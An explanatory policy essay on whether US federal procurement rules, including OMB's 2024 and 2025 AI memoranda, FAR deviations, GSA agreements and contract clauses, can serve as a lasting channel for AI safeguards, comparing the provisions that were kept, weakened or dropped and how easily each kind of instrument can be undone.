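# Federal procurement requirements as a lasting channel for AI safeguards

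## How the federal government buys AI and who sets the terms

Federal procurement is how US government agencies buy goods and services from private companies. Since 2024 the White House has used it to set conditions on artificial intelligence. For example, an agency that wants a chatbot or a fraud detector can ask the vendor to allow independent testing or to keep government data out of model training. These conditions, called procurement requirements, bind only companies that choose to sell to the government, whereas regulation binds companies whether or not they do.

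Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. Some people who favour AI safeguards have therefore turned to federal procurement rules, hoping that a condition placed there might outlast the president who introduced it. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on how agencies buy AI and who sets the terms.

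### From statute to signed contract

A purchasing condition passes through several hands before it reaches a vendor.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Whoever the text names, here mostly the White House and agencies | Advancing American AI Act (2022) |
| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies | Order 14179 on American leadership in AI (2025) |
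| OMB memorandum | The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Agencies, not vendors | M-25-22 on buying AI (2025) |
| Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) | The FAR Council | Agencies and their buying staff; vendors only through clauses | Part 12 on commercial products |
| Agency supplement or class deviation | A single agency | That agency's buying staff; vendors only through clauses | The General Services Administration's AI clause (2026) |
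| Solicitation | The buying agency | Companies that want the award | A scoring rule that rewards outside testing |
| Signed contract and its clauses | The agency and the vendor together | Both of them | The Department of Energy's AI clause (2026) |

The OMB memorandum is the easiest of these to misread, because it directs agencies rather than vendors. Two memoranda set the general rules for civilian AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers how agencies use AI, and OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers how they buy it. Both date from 3 April 2025 and replaced memoranda from the Biden administration. In a footnote to the memorandum on use, OMB specifies that it "governs only agencies' own use of AI" and creates no rights or obligations for the public. A vendor is bound only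 once an official has turned a memorandum's instruction into a contract term.

A recent case shows how a presidential order becomes a contract term. In 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and OMB followed with a memorandum on "unbiased AI principles". The Department of Energy then issued an acquisition letter telling its buying staff to insert an AI clause in the relevant solicitations and contracts. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) traces this sequence in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*. She notes that the department treats compliance as "material" to eligibility for award and payment, so a vendor that falls short may lose the contract. A company had no obligation to the department under these principles until it signed a contract containing the clause.

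The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the government-wide rulebook for buying, and agencies add their own supplements. Changing either normally takes formal rulemaking, with a published proposal and time for public comment. An agency that needs to move faster can authorise a class deviation, which lets it depart from its acquisition rules for a whole class of contracts before any rulemaking. Much federal buying now takes place under deviations. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, began rewriting all of it and posted model deviation text that virtually every agency adopted. By 18 September 2026 the council had opened eight of the 12 formal rulemakings that the rewrite requires, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

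The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government-wide contracts other agencies buy through, took the same shortcut for AI, issuing a long-awaited AI clause as a deviation around the end of September 2026. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some of those who had commented on the earlier draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

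Agencies can also shape vendors' behaviour without a general rule, by writing preferences into a solicitation, the document that invites offers. A preference can be a floor, which a vendor must meet to be eligible, or what Tillipman calls a discriminator, which earns a better rating. She thinks the discriminator often has more force at first, because companies adjust before anyone announces a mandate. Her example is the pre-release evaluation of frontier models that President Trump created by executive order in 2026. The order makes participation voluntary and disclaims any licensing regime, but an agency could still give credit for participation when comparing bids, and a later solicitation could require it.

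### The officials

Generally, only a contracting officer can commit the government to a FAR contract. Under FAR's *1.602-1 Authority*, contracting officers can enter into, administer and terminate contracts, within written limits on their authority. They may not sign until they have ensured that the purchase meets the requirements of law, executive orders and regulations. Every instruction from above therefore depends on the contracting officer knowing about it and finding a clause that carries it out.

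OMB requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, who is responsible for the agency's use of AI and for managing the risks. In the largest agencies, the officer must be a senior executive or equivalent. Agencies can give the title to an existing official, such as the chief information officer. The officer promotes the adoption of AI and also oversees compliance with the risk rules for high-impact AI, and these two duties can conflict. OMB classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

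The same official can waive those rules for a particular application. A waiver needs a written finding that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The chief AI officer must personally decide on each waiver, recertify it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB's list of the officer's duties does not include the power to sign, refuse or end a contract. A chief AI officer who wants a term in an agreement has to persuade a contracting officer to include it. For that purpose, OMB tells agencies to plan AI purchases in teams that combine buying staff with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights.

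OMB buys little AI itself. Its influence comes from the memoranda, the reports agencies must send it, and the council of chief AI officers it chairs, which will lapse in April 2030 unless OMB's director extends it. GSA's influence is commercial. It says it oversees more than $126 billion in products and services through federal contracts. Its main instrument for software is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated agreements from which other agencies place orders.

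### How a frontier model reaches an agency

The most visible route is direct purchasing. In August 2025 GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Schedule, and it has since struck government-wide deals with developers under its OneGov programme. Its agreement with OpenAI, announced in September 2026, runs for 27 months and halves the price of usage, with no minimum order. Agencies can order from OpenAI directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces, and the deal includes GSA's own AI terms. A month later GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, at a 40% discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

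The legal route largely determines who writes the terms. Tillipman describes the main routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026). The most common is a commercial purchase under FAR Part 12, which restricts the government's ability to impose conditions beyond those customary in the marketplace. The vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy, are the starting point. The government can ask for more, but often has to pay for it.

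An agency that orders from the Schedule gets the terms GSA negotiated and has little authority to change them, so one GSA clause can reach buyers across the government. Within the FAR, a negotiated procurement under Part 15 leaves the most room for tailored terms, but it is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI. The Pentagon has often gone outside the FAR through "other transaction" agreements, which Congress allows for research, prototypes and some production. The terms of these agreements are whatever the two sides agree to. In 2025 the Pentagon used them to make awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

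Agencies also get models inside other products. Many get AI, such as Microsoft Copilot, as an upgrade to office software they already license, and an agency that wanted different AI terms would have to renegotiate the whole software deal. In other cases, a contractor builds the model into a larger system. The military, for example, uses Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that in such arrangements, the agreement between the developer and the contractor may govern how the model behaves in the field, regardless of what the developer has signed with the Pentagon.

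OMB's buying rules do not cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, or AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work. A word processor bought mainly for its AI would probably be covered, so applying the rules will take some judgement as AI spreads through ordinary software.

Tillipman thinks that buying AI on commercial terms makes it hard for agencies to obtain audit rights, transparency or protection against dependence on a single vendor. She considers this a larger failure than developers restricting the government, which was the main subject of public argument in 2026. If she is right, anyone trying to put safeguards into contracts starts at a disadvantage when agencies buy on commercial terms, as they most often do.

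### Options, flowdown and termination

A federal contract commonly runs for a base period followed by option periods, which only the government can choose to exercise. New rules can be applied to an existing contract when an agency exercises an option. OMB applied its 2025 buying memorandum to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after its release, and to any option exercised after that point. An AI contract from 2024 therefore came under the new rules when the agency first exercised an option after September 2025. A later administration could also remove terms when it exercises an option.

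A flowdown requirement obliges the main contractor to pass a clause on to its subcontractors and suppliers. The Energy Department's AI clause has one that applies at every tier. Even without such a requirement, a contractor that certifies its compliance can be liable under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, if a supplier's failure makes the certification false. The contractor therefore has a reason to write the government's terms into its own supply agreements, so a developer with no federal contract may still face federal conditions when it sells to a federal contractor.

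The government can terminate a contract for default when a vendor fails to perform, and the vendor may have to cover the extra cost of buying elsewhere. It can also terminate for convenience, without any fault by the vendor. It then pays for work already done and some of the costs of stopping, but generally not for the profit the vendor expected on the rest. Vendors have no matching right under the standard terms. If they object to how the government is behaving, they must typically keep performing and claim money afterwards under the Contract Disputes Act. Other transaction agreements fall outside that act, and Tillipman observes that the parties therefore have only the remedies they wrote into the agreement.

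On paper, a federal contract restrains the seller much more than the buyer. A president can also act outside the contract. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, President Trump directed every agency to stop using the company's products. A court later temporarily blocked the order, and GSA's expanded agreement with Anthropic followed in October.

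### The exemption for national security systems

Neither of OMB's April 2025 memoranda applies to AI that is part of a national security system. The statutory definition, reproduced in NIST's glossary entry *national security system*, covers information systems that involve intelligence activities, military codes, the command of forces or equipment integral to a weapon, and systems critical to directly fulfilling military or intelligence missions. The mission category excludes routine administrative systems such as payroll.

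The exemption applies to individual systems rather than whole departments. The civilian memoranda still cover an ordinary personnel tool at the Pentagon, but a model that proposes targets falls under separate policies instead, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. OMB exempts intelligence agencies from the procurement memorandum entirely. The rules people usually mean by federal AI procurement policy therefore don't cover some of the most serious uses of frontier models.

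### The argument in five premises

Procurement could be a lasting channel for AI safeguards because purchasing rules attract less attention than regulations on AI companies, which are conspicuous targets for a government that dislikes them. Every administration also needs to buy things, and staff copy clauses from one contract to the next. Safeguards will survive this way and be worth having only if five things are true.

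1. Purchasing rules outlast changes of government. Tillipman writes that federal risk frameworks "outlast the administrations that create them". She cites FedRAMP, the security programme for cloud services, which began as OMB guidance and later became statute. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, holds that only legislation creates constraints that survive a change of supplier or of president. Tillipman herself is harder to place than that quotation suggests: in her March essay, Tillipman argued that contracts with individual vendors lack the durability of statutes. Her two positions fit together if the channel disciplines companies well and the government badly, and she says roughly that in June.

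2. Officials go on applying the rules. There is some early evidence for this in Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*: at least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, and the Trump administration kept the post, the council and the agencies' governance boards. The doubt concerns the people who do the buying. According to *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, retirements, buyouts and layoffs are hollowing out the acquisition workforce that has to exercise the judgement.

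3. What persists is still a safeguard. Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024), in *The Federal Government’s Power of the Purse*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, treat procurement as a means of supporting responsible use of AI. Evidence from the states is less encouraging. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), call procurement a first line of defence and find that contracts fix governance choices for years, sometimes a decade or more. They also found that 77% of the provisions in AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah were standard boilerplate, while 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. A contract can last a long time with very little in it.

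4. The government has enough bargaining power to get the safeguard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points to a record of using federal purchasing power to enforce policy among suppliers, and the reporters behind Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describe the Pentagon's contract terms as potential de facto rules for the industry. Against this, the Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a comment on GSA's draft clause, warned that terms unique to the government would shrink the pool of suppliers and raise prices.

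5. Terms that matter for frontier risks can be written into a contract and enforced. A post in this spirit, the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement*, makes the case that defence buyers can influence how a system is designed before anyone deploys it. Tillipman is sceptical about enforcement, at least where the government is the party that has to be held to the terms. A dispute may take months or years to resolve, by which time the contested use has already happened, and she expects more from technical controls that the vendor keeps in its own hands.

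## What the 2024 memoranda required and what their replacements kept

The Biden White House issued its rules for using and buying AI in two memoranda in 2024. A new administration replaced both in April 2025, little more than six months after the second. Their replacement is an early test of whether purchasing rules outlast changes of government. OMB kept much of the text but dropped the terms closest to the safety work of frontier developers, which had barely begun to apply.

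### M-24-10: rules for using AI

Both memoranda grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, and two earlier statutes that called for such guidance. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued the first, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 March 2024. Usually called M-24-10, it set rules for the AI that agencies use, whether they build it or buy it.

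The strictest rules applied to two categories of AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation, and the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. AI was safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A model used to decide who gets a housing benefit would be rights-impacting, and one used to control a dam would be safety-impacting. For each category, OMB also listed 14 uses that agencies had to presume were covered, including uses in nuclear reactors and mortgage underwriting.

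By 1 December 2024 agencies had to adopt nine minimum practices for AI in either category, or stop using it:

- an impact assessment
- testing in real-world conditions
- a review by someone who had not worked on the system
- continuous monitoring
- a fresh human review of the risks at least once a year
- mitigation of any new risks
- training for operators
- human oversight of significant decisions
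- public notice in plain language

Agencies had six more duties for rights-impacting AI. They had to check whether the system worked worse for some demographic groups and reduce harmful disparities. They had to consult affected communities and monitor for discrimination after deployment. They had to notify people of adverse decisions, offer them human review and, where practicable, let them choose a human alternative to the AI.

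An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular application, on the same grounds that apply under the current rules. The officer could also decide, after a documented risk assessment, that a listed use did not meet the definition, and then had to report that decision to OMB within 30 days. OMB could grant an agency one extension of up to a year.

M-24-10 made only nonbinding recommendations about procurement. Young encouraged agencies to include risk terms in contracts for generative AI, particularly for "dual-use foundation models", the executive order's name for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The suggested terms included adequate testing and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OMB promised to issue a separate policy on contracts later.

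### M-24-18: terms for buying AI

That policy was Young's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18. It is dated 24 September 2024, but the White House did not announce it until 3 October, in *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). Like the current rules, it bound agencies, not vendors.

How far each term bound the agency depends on the verb. "Must" is an instruction, while "should" and "are encouraged to" are advice. Much of the wording falls between the two. An agency that "must, to the greatest extent practicable" include a term can conclude that doing so was not practicable, and one that "must consider" a term can think about it and leave it out.

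AI contracts in general had to set out who owned what and address how the vendor managed data, including disclosure of any copyrighted material in the training data. To avoid dependence on a single vendor, they also had to provide for portable data and models, transfer of knowledge to agency staff and transparent pricing, where relevant and practicable. In the copy of the memorandum in AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024), the ban on training commercial models with agency data is only a recommendation. It appears in a list of best practices, and the verb is "should".

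For rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, Section 4(d) required agencies to obtain the vendor information they needed to monitor the system and comply with M-24-10. Agencies had to consider eight categories of information, such as performance for different demographic groups, the source and quality of training data, and the system's known limitations. They had to obtain a category only if they needed it to satisfy a law or policy.

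The testing terms were firmer. Contracts had to let the agency evaluate the system regularly throughout the contract and give it enough access and time for any required real-world testing. Alternatively, the vendor could run the tests and hand over detailed results. For its own independent evaluations, the agency had to use data it had chosen itself and, where practicable, keep that data from the vendor. Contracts could not bar an agency from disclosing how it tested a system or what it found. Where appropriate, the vendor also had to supply results of tests for discrimination.

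The terms for fixing problems were less strict. Agencies "should consider" requiring vendors to correct unwanted behaviour, or to return to an earlier version if a new one fell short of performance standards.

Agencies had to include an incident-reporting term in contracts "to the greatest extent practicable". The term would require the vendor to have a process for disclosing serious incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, or in a timely manner depending on severity. Each agency could define "serious", and Young's examples included loss of life and major disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty covered only the system the agency had bought, so an alarming result in a developer's internal tests of its next model would not have triggered it.

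Section 4(e) set further terms for rights-impacting AI that supported the notice and appeal duties in M-24-10. If an agency needed the vendor's help to explain or review the refusal of a benefit, the contract had to provide for the necessary access and information.

Section 4(f), on general-purpose generative AI, came closest to addressing frontier models. It applied to what OMB called "general use enterprise-wide" systems, meaning those bought for tasks too varied to define in advance and used across several parts of an agency, or bought through a contract open to several organisations. Young gave GSA's Multiple Award Schedule as an example of such a contract. A chatbot licence for a whole department would count, but a narrow tool for one office would not.

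Contracts for these systems had to require the vendor to:

- mark realistic synthetic images, audio and video so that people could identify them as AI-generated
- document how it trained and evaluated the model, including the data, computing power and architecture
- follow best practices to prevent harmful output, and make best efforts to filter known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images out of the training data
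- document its testing before and after deployment, the results of red-teaming (including by third parties) and the steps it took to fix problems

OMB mostly offered advice on what those tests should cover. Agencies could choose the risks, and OMB encouraged them to require documentation on nine, beginning with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. As part of the evidence, they could accept test reports from the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that then evaluated frontier models. Agencies also had to consider requiring protections against unlawful use, such as refusals of prohibited requests. OMB advised them to consider the energy needed to train and run the model.

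A footnote further limited the requirement to enterprise-wide contracts. In other contracts for generative AI, agencies were "strongly encouraged" to include the terms where appropriate.

### Why OMB replaced them

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the memoranda stayed in force. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). On 3 April Russell Vought, the new director of OMB, issued the replacements, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. OMB could hardly have withdrawn the old guidance without replacing it, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act still called for guidance on both subjects.

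The administration argued that the old rules slowed agencies down. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". OMB therefore now directs agencies to limit their risk policies to the minimum number of requirements necessary for trustworthy use.

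Some criticism of the old rules was practical rather than political. The Federation of American Scientists had found that the growing body of AI guidance, on top of the existing procurement rules, could be hard for agencies and vendors to navigate, and that it was unclear when in a purchase to do the risk assessments. The federation describes M-25-21 as having similar elements to M-24-10 but being more flexible and relying more on the agencies.

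Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* (2024) put the procurement memorandum M-24-18 at 36 pages, and its replacement, M-25-22, has 13. Much of what OMB cut was advice, so length is a poor measure of the rules' strength.

### Provision by provision

The table compares the two pairs of memoranda. "Must" and "should" follow the wording of the memoranda, and "none" means neither memorandum in the pair has an equivalent term.

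| Provision | 2024 pair | 2025 pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Must appoint one; grade GS-15 or above in smaller agencies | Must keep or appoint one; GS-14 is enough in smaller agencies | Kept |
| Governance boards in the largest agencies | Must meet at least twice a year | Must exist; no set frequency | Weakened |
| Inventories of AI uses | Must publish yearly, with detail on risks | Must publish yearly; OMB decides the detail | Kept |
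| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting; two lists of 14 presumed uses | High-impact; one list of 15 | Weakened |
| Minimum practices | Nine, plus six for rights-impacting AI | Seven | Weakened |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer, with written reasons | Same test | Kept |
| Pilot programmes | Practices apply | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer | Weakened |
| Human review and appeal | Must offer where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Must offer when appropriate, for all high-impact AI | Kept, wider scope |
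| Notice of adverse decisions; choice of a human alternative | Must, with exceptions | None | Dropped |
| Ban on training commercial models with agency data | Should include | Must have data terms, which should contain the ban; non-public data only | Kept, firmer but narrower |
| Protection against dependence on one vendor | Must, where relevant and practicable | Must, where applicable | Kept |
| Agency's right to test and monitor | Must secure for rights- and safety-impacting AI | Must secure for AI contracts generally, where applicable | Kept, wider scope |
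| Freedom to disclose test results | Must preserve | Must preserve inside government only | Weakened |
| Vendor documentation | Must obtain what compliance requires | Should obtain enough for the impact assessment | Weakened |
| Vendor's discrimination tests | Must obtain results where appropriate | None | Dropped |
| Incident reporting | Must include, as far as practicable; 72 hours or timely | None | Dropped |
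| Terms for general-purpose generative AI | Must include in enterprise-wide contracts | None; OMB promises a playbook | Dropped |
| Changes to existing contracts | Must update those for rights- and safety-impacting AI | Only when an agency exercises an option | Weakened |
| Preference for American AI | None | Policy to maximise its use | Added |

Some of these verdicts need explaining.

The single high-impact category keeps the old "principal basis" test. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact is shorter, partly because it merges two old lists that overlapped. But it also drops several uses, including election systems, industrial emissions, emotion detection, tenant screening and child custody. Some of these can still count as high-impact, because the new definition covers access to education, housing, credit and employment, but officials now have to recognise them without the list.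 The definition no longer covers effects on the climate or environment.

M-25-21 also makes it easier to take a listed use out of the category. Only the chief AI officer could do so under M-24-10, but now any "appropriate agency official" can, provided that the official notifies the chief AI officer in writing.

The replacement memoranda kept the minimum practices of testing, impact assessments, monitoring, operator training and human oversight. Independent review is now part of the impact assessment. An option for users and the public to submit feedback replaced consultation with affected communities. The requirement to measure and reduce disparities between groups was only partly replaced, by a requirement that the impact assessment describe effects on civil rights and any planned steps against unlawful discrimination. A named individual must also now sign to accept the risk, which could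 improve accountability.

The loss of individual notice weakens the right of appeal. People can still seek human review, but agencies no longer have a general duty under the memorandum to tell them when AI has led to a decision against them. Someone who doesn't know that a model flagged their claim as fraudulent has little reason to ask for human review.

The ban on training with government data, by contrast, was strengthened. OMB now requires AI contracts to include terms on the use of government data, in line with each agency's own process. That process should ensure that contracts permanently prohibit training on non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. The link between these provisions is hard to follow because the lettering in M-25-22 starts at (b) and the cross-reference points to the wrong paragraph, but on a sensible reading the ban is more than a best practice. It no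 longer covers data that is already public.

The 2025 testing terms also apply more broadly and are arguably stronger, at least on paper. M-24-18 guaranteed regular evaluation only for rights- and safety-impacting AI, whereas OMB now lists it among the terms for AI contracts generally. Agencies must also, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed systems before choosing one.

The preference for American AI is broad but vague. It applies "consistent with applicable law", and neither memorandum sets a quota or defines what makes an AI product American.

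### Eleven days

The dates matter as much as the wording, because most of M-24-18 had a delayed start.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2024 | OMB signs M-24-18 |
| 1 December 2024 | Duties for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI begin, including those for contracts |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 March 2025 | M-24-18's general terms begin to apply to new solicitations |
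| 3 April 2025 | OMB rescinds M-24-10 and M-24-18 |
| 30 September 2025 | M-25-22's terms begin to apply to new solicitations |
| 3 April 2026 | Deadline for agencies to document M-25-21's minimum practices |

M-24-18's general terms applied to solicitations issued at least 180 days after 24 September 2024, or from 23 March 2025. OMB rescinded the memorandum 11 days later. Agencies usually take longer than that to go from a solicitation to a signed contract, so few contracts, if any, can have included the generative AI terms because of this rule. Some agencies may have adopted the terms early or when exercising an option.

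The duties for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI lasted longer, about four months. Agencies had to identify the relevant contracts by 1 November 2024 and make them comply by 1 December. For existing contracts, the duties covered sections 4(d) and 4(e) but only one paragraph of section 4(f), the instruction to consider protections against unlawful use. New contracts for these uses had to follow the whole memorandum from 1 December. A general-purpose model bought for such a use could therefore have come with a duty to document red-teaming, but an ordinary office chatbot would not have.

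For 180 days after 3 April, neither memorandum's general contract terms applied to new solicitations. During this gap, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Schedule, the type of contract that section 4(f) had named. The gap was longer for the rules on use, because agencies had a year to document the new minimum practices. Although OMB's instruction had lapsed, agencies could continue the old practices in the meantime, and any term already in a signed contract stayed there until someone changed it.

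The provisions OMB kept were therefore not continuously in force. An agency could have lost its duty to secure testing rights in April 2025 and regained a broader one in September. In between, it would have decided for itself whether to secure those rights.

### How little concerned the developer

Most provisions in both pairs of memoranda govern what an agency itself does with AI, including impact assessments, operator training, oversight and appeals. Terms on data, ownership and switching vendors protect the government as a customer. AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, classifies M-24-18 as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector, and AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) gives its successor, M-25-22, the same label.

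The main exceptions were in section 4(f). Three of its six paragraphs dealt with how the developer trained its model, prevented harmful output and tested for risks. Even these mostly required disclosure. A vendor had to hand over its red-teaming results, but no result would have disqualified the model. The section only encouraged tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Neither 2024 memorandum required a developer to protect its model weights from theft, to limit risky uses of a model inside the company, or to delay a release if safeguards were inadequate.

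Disclosure would still have been somewhat useful. An agency with detailed test results could have compared developers and declined to buy from a careless one, and that prospect might have encouraged better testing. The terms didn't apply long enough for anyone to find out whether it would.

The 2025 memoranda keep none of section 4(f)'s mandatory terms on training, harmful output or red-teaming. OMB encourages agencies to document a purchased model's known limitations and the origin of its training data, and to keep testing how well it works. M-26-04, OMB's later memorandum on "unbiased AI", has terms for language models but serves a different purpose. Agencies may still ask for red-teaming results under M-25-22, and its broader testing rights would help them check what vendors tell them. Whether they do so now depends on the agency and on what the vendor will accept.

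## What durability means and what it takes to undo each kind of rule

A purchasing rule can survive a change of government in one respect and lapse in another. OMB's instruction to secure testing rights, for example, appears in both the 2024 and the 2025 memoranda but lapsed for most new contracts in between. It helps to split durability into four senses:

- Text: the wording stays in the rulebook or the contract.
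- Legal duty: somebody still has an obligation to follow it.
- Practice: officials and vendors still do what the wording requires.
- Purpose: the practice still serves the aim its authors had in mind.

### Where the four senses come apart

If a contract requires an AI vendor to report serious incidents and the agency stops asking for the reports, the clause still binds the vendor, but the reporting ends. The clause keeps some value because a later official can start enforcing it without negotiating anything new.

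The reporting duty can also weaken if it goes unenforced for years. A False Claims Act case requires a violation that was material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays in full while knowing of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A vendor that had ignored the reporting clause for years, with the agency's knowledge, would have a good defence.

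A rule can also stay in the rulebook after an agency has told its staff to follow different text. During the current rewrite of the FAR, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instructed its contracting officers to follow model deviation text "instead of FAR Part 1 as codified", even though the old Part 1 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

A practice can also outlast the rule that required it. An agency that built a testing team to comply with M-24-10 was free to keep testing after OMB rescinded the memorandum. But no one could make it continue, and the next budget cut might have ended the work without any rule change.

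Purpose is the hardest sense of durability to judge. One administration might use its right to test a model to check for dangerous errors, and the next might use the same right to check for political slant. The wording, the duty and the testing would all survive, but the people who wrote the clause might not consider that a success.

A lawyer can usually tell from documents whether the text and the duty survive. Assessing durability in the other two senses requires evidence of what officials do. Legal instruments differ mainly in how hard it is to end the duty.

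### Who can end each rule, and how fast

| Instrument | Who can end it | Procedure | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | A new act, or an expiry date in the old one | Usually years |
| Ordinary regulation | The agency that issued it, Congress or a court | A new rulemaking with public comment, a resolution of disapproval, or a lawsuit | A year or more; a few months by resolution |
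| FAR rule | The FAR Council, Congress or a court | The same | The same |
| Class deviation | The agency that issued it | A new deviation or a withdrawal | Days |
| OMB memorandum | OMB's director | A new memorandum | A day, or longer if OMB writes a replacement |
| Executive order | The president | A new order | A day |
| Signed contract | Both parties together, or the government alone by terminating | A modification, a termination or an unused option | Days to a year |

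Statutes are the hardest to undo, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A law with an expiry date is an exception, because its opponents only have to wait for it to lapse.

To repeal an ordinary regulation, an agency must generally propose the repeal, invite comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. The Administrative Procedure Act sets these requirements but exempts matters relating to contracts from the comment process. A separate procurement statute fills most of the gap by requiring publication for comment when a procurement policy has a significant effect outside the agency or imposes significant costs on contractors.

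Congress can cancel recent rules faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, by passing a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster if they act within a set period. The president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto, so the procedure works best just after a change of government, when a new president and a friendly Congress inherit rules they dislike. Rules that agencies finish late in a session, which in an election year usually means after a cut-off in the summer, remain open to cancellation in the next one.

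Cancellation also prevents the agency from reissuing the rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. The act covers FAR rules as well as ordinary regulations, and Congress used it in 2017 against a FAR rule on contractors' labour-law violations. An administration that rushed an AI safeguard into the FAR in its last months could therefore leave the safeguard worse off than if it had issued a memorandum, because a later president can reissue a rescinded memorandum at will.

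OMB took ten weeks to replace its AI memoranda after President Trump ordered a revision in January 2025. Most of that time presumably went into writing the new ones, since rescinding a memorandum requires little more than a signature. OMB can also set a memorandum to expire. Its later memorandum on "unbiased AI" expires after two years unless the director extends it, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

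A FAR rule is about as hard to repeal as an ordinary regulation. OMB memoranda and class deviations, which contain most of the current AI purchasing policy, are much easier to repeal. If purchasing rules do outlast ordinary regulations, the reason must be habit, low visibility or the contracts already signed, rather than the formal repeal procedure.

Signed contracts have some legal protection from later rule changes. FAR amendments generally apply only to contracts awarded after they take effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* explains. A vendor that has agreed to a safeguard therefore stays bound by it even if the underlying rule is later repealed, and a new safeguard doesn't automatically apply to existing contracts.

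The government can still end a safeguard by terminating the whole agreement that contains it. According to ML Strategies, a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, directs agency heads to terminate agreements with companies that have repeatedly engaged in certain conduct.

### What the FAR overhaul changed

The rewrite of the FAR shows how much the speed of a change depends on the instrument used. President Trump began it on 15 April 2025 with Executive Order 14275, *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement* (2025). He argued that the FAR had grown to more than 2,000 pages and become a barrier to doing business with the government, which spends nearly $1 trillion a year on procurement. He wanted to keep only provisions that are required by statute or essential to sound procurement.

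The first model deviations came out on 2 May, 17 days after the order. The first formal proposals followed more than 13 months later, on 23 June 2026. Wiley noted in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that people widely expected the final rules to take effect in 2026. That may have been optimistic, because the firm wrote on a later page, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), that it expected the last proposals only by the end of that year.

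Agencies were therefore buying under the new text long before the public could formally comment on it. PilieroMazza's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2025), written for government contractors, warned that this raised serious questions about regulatory stability and transparency. Formal rulemaking protects an AI safeguard in the FAR only if agencies don't bypass that process with deviations, as virtually all of them did in 2025 at the White House's direction.

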